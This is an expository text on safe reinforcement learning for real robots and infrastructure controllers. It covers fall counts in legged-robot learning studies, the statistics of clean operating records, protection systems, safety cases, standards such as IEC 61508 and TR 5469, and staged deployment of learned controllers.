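Real falls vary greatly in the damage and delay they cause. *Design and Control of a Recovery System for Legged Robots* (2021) warns that a broken part can delay testing by days, weeks or even months. But *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls of a light two-legged robot on surfaces that included concrete, with only two minor failures, caused by loose screws and glue. In most cases the robot was walking again within three to five seconds. The same number of falls might be ruinous for a heavier robot, so a count of falls is hard to interpret without knowing the damage they caused.

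### Learning to walk on the real robot

Some surfaces, such as a soft mattress or a rubber doormat full of crevices, are hard to simulate. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged Minitaur robot weighing about 7 kg entirely on the real mattress and doormat, without a pretrained policy.

The researchers' main aim was to save human labour. The robot learned two skills together, walking forwards and walking backwards, and software picked whichever direction would take it back towards the centre of the training area. After each fall, a hand-written controller took more than 12 seconds to stand the robot up. The Lagrangian method discouraged the robot from tilting more than 15° forwards or backwards, or 30° to the side.

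On flat ground, two of three training runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two. Earlier work had needed hundreds of interventions in a single run. The harder surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets, mostly because the training area was smaller.

A run without manual resets can still include many falls, because the robot gets up by itself. Ha and colleagues counted falls only in simulation. There, the robot fell about 40 times before it learned to walk with their method, and over 100 times with the same algorithm without a safety constraint. A fixed penalty of the ideal size led to even fewer falls, but finding that size would take many trial runs, which is impractical on a real robot.

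Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, tried to prevent falls. When their four-legged A1 robot got too high, too low or too tilted, or moved sideways too fast, a recovery controller took over for one second. The learner received a penalty for each step under the recovery controller, which gave it a reason to avoid takeovers.

The table shows both groups' training on real robots. "Random" means that the learner had no pretrained policy.

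| Task | Starting policy | Time | Falls | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground (Ha) | Random | 1.5 hours | Not counted | 0, 0 and 2 in three runs |
| Walking on a mattress (Ha) | Random | 5.5 hours | Not counted | 20–30 |
| Walking on a doormat (Ha) | Random | 4.5 hours | Not counted | 20–30 |
| Walking with less energy (Yang) | Random | 45 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Walking with feet close together (Yang) | Random | 29 minutes | 0 | 0 |
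| Balancing on two legs (Yang) | Trained in simulation | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | Not stated |

The only pretrained learner in the table is also the only one in Yang's experiments that fell, but its task was harder, so the fall doesn't show that pretraining made it less safe. Yang and colleagues used a pretrained policy because the task would otherwise have needed too many trials. The recovery controller was active on about 82% of the steps in that task at the start and still on 67% at the end. In the task of walking with less energy, this figure dropped from 20% to almost zero.

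Yang's "random" learners also had help from engineers, who supplied much of the knowledge that kept the robot upright. The learners chose settings such as how often the robot stepped, while a conventional controller calculated the force for each motor. The standard methods that Yang and colleagues considered for comparison could not complete even the first batch of ten attempts on the real robot without falling.

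Before training, the researchers ran a random policy on the real robot to adjust the limits that triggered the recovery controller. The table includes only falls from the training that followed. A complete count would also include any falls from this earlier stage, just as a complete count for the apple experiment would include its tuning runs.

Looking further ahead reduced falls but kept the recovery controller in charge for longer. In simulation, the controller returned control to the learner only if the learner's next actions seemed safe. Without this check, the robot fell 551 times in the narrow-footed task. With a check of the next 0.32 seconds, the robot fell 204 times and earned about 6% less reward, and the recovery controller was in charge for nearly twice as many steps.

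### When pretraining helps and when it misleads

In one of Yang's experiments, pretraining for safety transferred badly to the real robot. An earlier method, Recovery RL, uses a network to predict falls, and the researchers pretrained this network in simulation on a policy designed to cause falls. On the real robot, the network predicted falls too often. Both methods avoided falls in the first round of the narrow-footed task, but Recovery RL left the robot little opportunity to learn because it kept the recovery controller active on 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for Yang's method.

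A recovery policy trained in simulation also performed worse on the real robot than a conventional controller tuned in simulation. The researchers suggest that the conventional controller had fewer settings that could be wrong. Simulation data were useful in both cases, but the policy's more flexible network had more ways to fit details that were true only in the simulator.

Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, argue for starting from a pretrained policy. Their A1 robot first learned in simulation to imitate movements such as a dog's pacing, then continued learning on grass, carpet, a doormat and memory foam. They considered pretraining crucial because pacing and side-stepping are naturally unstable.

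They expected their robot to fall on unfamiliar ground, so they also pretrained a policy for getting up. In simulation, they dropped the robot from about half a metre at random angles until it learned to roll over and stand. The learned policy was much quicker than the manufacturer's routine, which took more than ten seconds. Faster recovery makes falls less disruptive, but it doesn't prevent them or the damage they cause.

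Learning from scratch later became much faster. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a robot learned to walk on each of several surfaces in about 20 minutes. After 10 minutes, it was taking large steps but losing its balance, and by 15 minutes, it was walking more cautiously. It fell much less often on memory foam than on hard, flat ground. A short training run limits the number of possible falls, much as HACO's short run limited collisions. However, ordinary walking is also easier to learn than the unstable movements that Smith and colleagues chose.

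Humanoid robots are a harder test because they fall more easily. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) uses a robot arm with force feedback as a teacher for a small humanoid, so people need to reset the humanoid less often. The humanoid improved a walking policy trained in simulation and learned a swinging movement from scratch. As in Yang's experiments, pretraining and learning from scratch were used for different tasks, so the results can't show how many falls pretraining prevented.

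*Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) provides a clearer example of recovery from bad pretraining. The researchers removed most of the energy-related penalties from a humanoid's training in one simulator. The resulting policy worked well in a second simulator but failed on the real robot. Several minutes of real data then improved it substantially. The experiment shows that a pretrained policy can be a useful starting point for learning even when it is not safe enough to use, and that success in two simulators does not guarantee success on a real robot.

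### Preferences about how a robot walks

Human preferences can produce a better gait than a hand-written reward, as they did for PEBBLE's simulated two-legged robot. But falls were not counted in that experiment or in the later ones that reduced the number of labels, so these results don't show that preferences make learning to walk safer.

Training a legged robot on human preferences could make it safer or less safe. A person comparing two clips of the robot would probably reject one that ends in a fall, which should teach the robot to stay upright. But the person might also prefer a smooth, fast walk to a slow shuffle, even though the shuffle is more stable on wet ground.

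### Different simulators, different errors

Cars and legged robots now do most of their dangerous practice in simulation, but their simulators are hard to get right for different reasons. A legged robot's simulator has to reproduce its motors and its contact with the ground. A car's simulator has to model tyres and brakes, and also predict how people will behave, such as whether a particular driver will let the car merge. Engineers can't measure that behaviour in advance the way they can measure friction.

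A small robot can correct some of these errors by learning on the real ground. It may fall a few times, but engineers can pad the floor or support it with a cable. The race car in the SOOPER experiments could likewise hit tyres without serious harm. A full-sized car can't safely learn by trial and error how close it can get to a cyclist, so an error about people that simulation misses is likely to appear first in traffic. The Tianjin experiment relied on a person to catch such errors, but a driverless taxi has no driver to do this.

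## What evidence would running physical infrastructure require?

Before letting a learned controller run a power grid or a hospital's cooling plant, an operator would want to know that the controller will almost never break a safety limit. The most direct evidence is a long record without violations, but ruling out rare failures this way takes a very long time.

### How long a clean record has to be

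Suppose that a controller has the same probability p of breaking a limit on every day, and that the days are independent. The chance of n days without a violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 100 clean days, the upper bound on the violation rate is just under 3% per day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 days takes about 30,000 clean days, which is 82 years at one site or 100 days at 300 sites. If one violation occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the total number of days tested across all sites, and the test takes about 158 days at 300 sites.

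Even this target may be too lenient. If each site had one violation per 10,000 days, a company with 300 sites would have a violation somewhere every 33 days on average. That might be acceptable if the violation were a slightly warm office, but not if it could cause a blackout.

Using many sites to gather evidence faster works only if the sites fail independently. If 300 cooling plants run the same policy from October to January, none of them experiences a heatwave, and a mistake in the policy's world model affects all of them. If all the sites always fail together, 100 days at 300 sites provide only 100 days of evidence, and the bound on the failure rate is 3% per day. The real bound lies between that figure and the bound for fully independent sites, and nobody can calculate it without knowing what causes the failures.

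The best-known version of this argument concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. The lower end follows from the same formula, since showing that the death rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles requires about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance.

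Measuring the death rate of self-driving cars precisely takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. At one death per 100 million miles, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 9.6 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale, and they call for new testing methods. Driverless taxis have since covered long distances, but in commercial service rather than in tests before release.

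### Why continued learning breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that p is constant, so the policy can't change during the test. If software updates the policy every night, each version runs for only one day at each site. With n = 1, the upper bound is 95% per day, so a clean day at one site provides almost no evidence about that version. With monthly updates, 30 clean days give a bound of 9.5% per day.

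A long record covering many versions still puts an upper bound on their average violation rate. But an operator needs to know whether tomorrow's version is safe, and a clean record of 30,000 days could easily come from 29,999 safe versions followed by one very dangerous one. Keeping each update small doesn't remove the problem, because a small change can push the system past a nearby limit. Some of the simulated penicillin policies broke their limit by less than 1% on average, but did so for hours.

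One way round this is to test the learning procedure instead of a single policy. Suppose 300 similar plants start from the same policy, use the same learning algorithm for a year and have no violations. If the plants are independent, the chance that another such plant would have a violation in its first year is below 1%. This would be strong evidence, but collecting it would require letting the controller learn on 300 real plants before anyone knew that this was safe. It also wouldn't cover the second year of learning.

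Changes to the plant cause a similar problem for a policy that doesn't learn. If the operator installs new servers or a new chiller, the earlier clean days are evidence about a different system.

### Why a protection system reduces the evidence needed

A separate protection system makes the statistics much more manageable. In the cooling plant, this could be a simple thermostat that starts a backup chiller when the server room reaches 26 °C. The room then overheats only if the learned controller lets it get too warm and the protection fails:

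violations per day = demands per day × chance that the protection fails on a demand

A *demand* is an event in which the protection has to act. Suppose the controller runs for 300 days without causing a demand, which puts the demand rate below 1 in 100 days. Engineers also trigger the protection 3,000 times on purpose, perhaps by warming its sensor, and it works every time, so its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives fewer than one violation in 100,000 days. Showing this directly would take 300,000 days without a violation, or about 820 years at one site.

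The multiplication is valid only if the protection fails no more often on real demands than in the tests. If the controller and the thermostat share a sensor that reads 3 °C too low, that fault can both cause the demand and make the protection fail. Each bound also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined result is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

The formula also shows how exploration can raise the bound on violations. If a controller that tries warmer water causes a demand every day instead of every 100 days, the bound rises from one violation in 100,000 days to one in 1,000, because the protection is as reliable as before but has to act a hundred times as often. Tests of a learning controller should therefore count demands as well as violations, since an increase in danger can be seen much sooner in the number of demands.

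### Building a safety case

Since no single test is enough, engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. For the cooling plant, the main claim might be that the server room will exceed 27 °C less than once in 10,000 days. It could rest on three smaller claims:

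- The learned controller seldom lets the room reach 26 °C. The evidence is the operating record of this version of the policy.
- The thermostat starts the backup chiller when the room reaches 26 °C. The evidence is its design and the tests in which engineers triggered it.
- The backup chiller can cool the room on the hottest day. The evidence is an engineering calculation and a test at full load.

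A reviewer then looks for ways the argument could fail. For example, both chillers might depend on the same power supply, or the backup might take too long to start. A good safety case answers such objections with evidence or lists them as remaining risks.

This structure makes it easier to see what an update affects. If the operator replaces the policy, the evidence for the first claim is out of date, but the evidence about the thermostat and the backup chiller still holds. If the learned controller were the plant's only protection, every update would undermine the whole case.

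Safety cases are already common practice in some industries, and UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around one.

### What the standards ask for

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general international standard for this kind of engineering. It deals with *functional safety*, the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection equipment working correctly. Engineers have to identify hazards, decide how reliable each safety function must be, check the finished system against those requirements, and assess later modifications.

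The required reliability can be extremely high. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, limits the reliability engineers may claim for one safety system to one dangerous failure per 100,000 demands if it seldom has to act, and one per billion hours if it works continuously. By the formula above, showing the second figure through operation alone would take three billion hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340,000 years.

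The standard therefore relies heavily on how engineers develop the system. According to the IEC draft, engineers generally can't calculate the probability of failures caused by design mistakes. If they meet all the requirements for avoiding and controlling such mistakes, they may claim to have reached the target.

In conventional software, engineers can trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it and test that code separately. Learned controllers fit this approach poorly because their training data largely replace the specification. If engineers add data to make a policy safer in heatwaves, they may also change how it responds to a broken fan, and they can't test the two responses separately inside the network. The most detailed official explanation of this problem is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged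 as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Deep learning models are likely to be in class II or III. The IEC draft covers class I, and also class II if engineers meet the requirements of a new specification, TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III.

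### Where online learning is allowed

TR 5469 also gives an example classification based on how the AI is used, which bears directly on unsafe exploration. The table adds examples from the cooling plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety-related system | A network decides when to start the backup chiller | No |
| B | Helps engineers develop a safety-related system | A network helps to choose the thermostat's setting | No |
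| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller affects how often the thermostat has to act | No |
| D | Separated from the safety function, with no effect on it | A controller can't affect the thermostat's work | Yes |

The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. An exploring controller therefore belongs at level C if exploration makes the room reach 26 °C more often, even if the controller can't switch off the thermostat. At level C, the classification allows learning only during development. To keep the controller at level D, an operator would have to restrict exploration so tightly that it had no effect on the protection.

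The report treats learning in service cautiously because continued learning can move a system's behaviour away from what engineers tested, and new data from ordinary conditions can outweigh data from the rare conditions that matter most for safety. It also warns about controllers that explore at random while connected to a dangerous process. But restricting exploration limits what a controller can learn about danger.

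These documents are still changing. The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition, and the IEC record gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date for the last vote.

TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, is also unfinished. According to the German project description, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect against AI. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples, and voting on a draft of it closed in April 2026.

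For cars, the corresponding document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which standards bodies can issue before a full international standard exists.

### Official guidance for infrastructure

In December 2025, cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries, led by the American agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. The advice covers power plants, water treatment and building management systems, among others.

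The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure when no human is involved in the decisions. They distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. Active systems need more caution because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. The agencies also say that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in these settings.

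Before choosing reinforcement learning, operators should ask whether an established technology would meet their needs, since a conventional controller outperformed every learned policy in the simulated penicillin reactor. If they still choose AI, CISA and its partners recommend testing it on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in production. Operators should also set performance and safety thresholds at which control returns to a conventional system.

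Human oversight also has to be maintained, because staff who rely on an AI controller for years may forget how to run the plant by hand and be unable to take over when it fails. TR 5469 adds that a human supervisor can make things worse. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road takes over from an autonomous car because it seems too cautious.

CISA and its partners recommend updating AI models with new operating data and validating them in simulation before deployment. This advice suits a controller that receives a tested update every few months better than one that changes its policy while running the plant. It is voluntary, unlike the reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces for grid operators.

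The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. AI is high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of such a component. An AI system that only reduces a plant's electricity use may therefore fall outside this category, even if its mistakes trigger the plant's protection system more often. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027.

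Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't trigger a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance and included them in the first one. Defining the changes in advance is easier for a thermostat setting that may move between two fixed values than for a neural network that may change in any direction.

### From recommendations to control

An operator can collect much of the necessary evidence before letting a controller act on the plant. One way is to extend the controller's authority in four stages, using each to answer a different question.

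| Stage | What the controller does | What the results can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | Suggests actions to an operator | How often experienced staff reject its suggestions | How safe it would be without the staff |
| Shadow operation | Calculates actions that nobody carries out | How often it would exceed written limits on its commands | What its own actions would lead to |
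| Limited authority | Acts within a narrow range, with a fallback | Demands and violations on the real plant | Safety outside that range |
| Wider authority | Acts over its full range | Rates of rare violations, given enough sites and time | Safety of later versions |

The first stage can also supply human feedback, because the software can record a preference whenever an operator rejects a suggestion and chooses another action. Collecting these preferences requires no unsafe exploration, since a person checks every action first. But an operator who rejects bad suggestions is partly responsible for the plant's clean record, so the rejections are better evidence about the controller than the number of violations.

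In shadow operation, a cooling controller would calculate about 105,000 actions in a year. If the actions were all independent and none exceeded its limits, the rate of exceeding limits would be below 1 in 35,000 actions. But the 12 actions calculated in an hour on a hot afternoon are nearly the same test repeated, so the evidence supports a weaker bound than this.

A more serious limitation of shadow operation is that the old controller still determines what happens next. If the learned controller would have warmed the water slightly every five minutes, the room should already be warmer by its tenth action. In shadow operation the room stays cool, so the learned controller is never tested on the conditions its own errors would create. Imitation-trained driving policies can score well on recordings and then drift off course for the same reason.

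Simulation can fill part of this gap if the simulator is accurate near the safety limits. TR 5469 calls for validating the simulator itself, for example by running the same scenarios on the real system. It also suggests checking the test data against each identified hazard. If the hazard is an overheating server room, the tests should include every known cause and reasonable variations of each. The test data should be large and varied enough to cover the states the plant can enter, and similar situations should produce stable results.

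Operators can first measure unsafe exploration on the real plant when they give the learned controller limited authority. They might let it set the chilled-water temperature within 1 °C of the old controller's choice, and only in mild weather. Alternating days between the two controllers, as in the BCOOLER tests, would show whether the learned controller causes more demands or violations than the old one.

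Each increase in the controller's authority needs its own evidence. A controller that has been safe within 1 °C of the old settings may enter unfamiliar states when it can change them by 5 °C. The earlier days without incident are still evidence that the protection and the sensors work, but they provide little evidence of how the policy behaves in the new range.

If the controller explores under limited authority, the operator can freeze the resulting policy before giving it more control. Suppose 300 sites use the same frozen policy for three months between updates. If no violations occur and the sites are independent, those 27,300 days of operation are enough to put the violation rate below about 1 in 9,100 days. With nightly updates, each version would run for only 300 days across all sites, enough to put the rate below about 1 in 100 days. Updating less often could therefore give an operator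 more evidence about each version while keeping much of the benefit of learning.

### Is a frozen policy with conventional protection enough?

For many plants, the best-supported choice today is a frozen policy behind a conventional protection system. The policy can learn in simulation and from recorded data, without exploring on the real system, and engineers can test the exact version they will install. The protection system can follow existing safety standards, and its reliability doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the network.

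Much of the energy saving from a learned controller may come before it learns anything on the real system. The data centre controller tested by Zhan and colleagues, for example, saved energy after learning only from recorded data. If further learning on the real system would save another 1%, an operator has to weigh that against triggering the protection system more often and doing more testing.

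The main objection is that the plant changes while the policy stays the same. Filters clog, equipment ages and tenants install new servers, so a policy that was safe in its first year may cause more demands in its third. The operator can monitor this by counting demands and return control to the old system when they become too frequent. Engineers can then retrain the policy offline and test it. This is slower than learning in service, but a cooling plant usually changes slowly enough to allow it.

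It is less convincing where conditions change faster than engineers can test an update. A legged robot that steps onto an unfamiliar surface has to adapt within seconds. A policy whose learned settings are frozen can do some of this by taking recent measurements as input and adjusting its actions to them. If that isn't enough, the robot may have to learn on the spot, and its protection then has to make falls rare or harmless.

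Conventional protection also needs a safe state to fall back on. A backup chiller can cool an overheated room, but disconnecting an overloaded power line may spread the failure. On a grid, a policy that causes frequent disconnections could be dangerous even if every protective device works. The policy's safety case would have to cover the whole network, including how other controllers respond.

Some dangers, such as passing a cyclist too closely, have no protection system because nobody has been able to specify the limit. Freezing a policy prevents further learning from introducing new mistakes, but any mistakes left from training remain. Human judgements are most useful for these dangers but also hardest to verify, because there is no independent limit to check them against.
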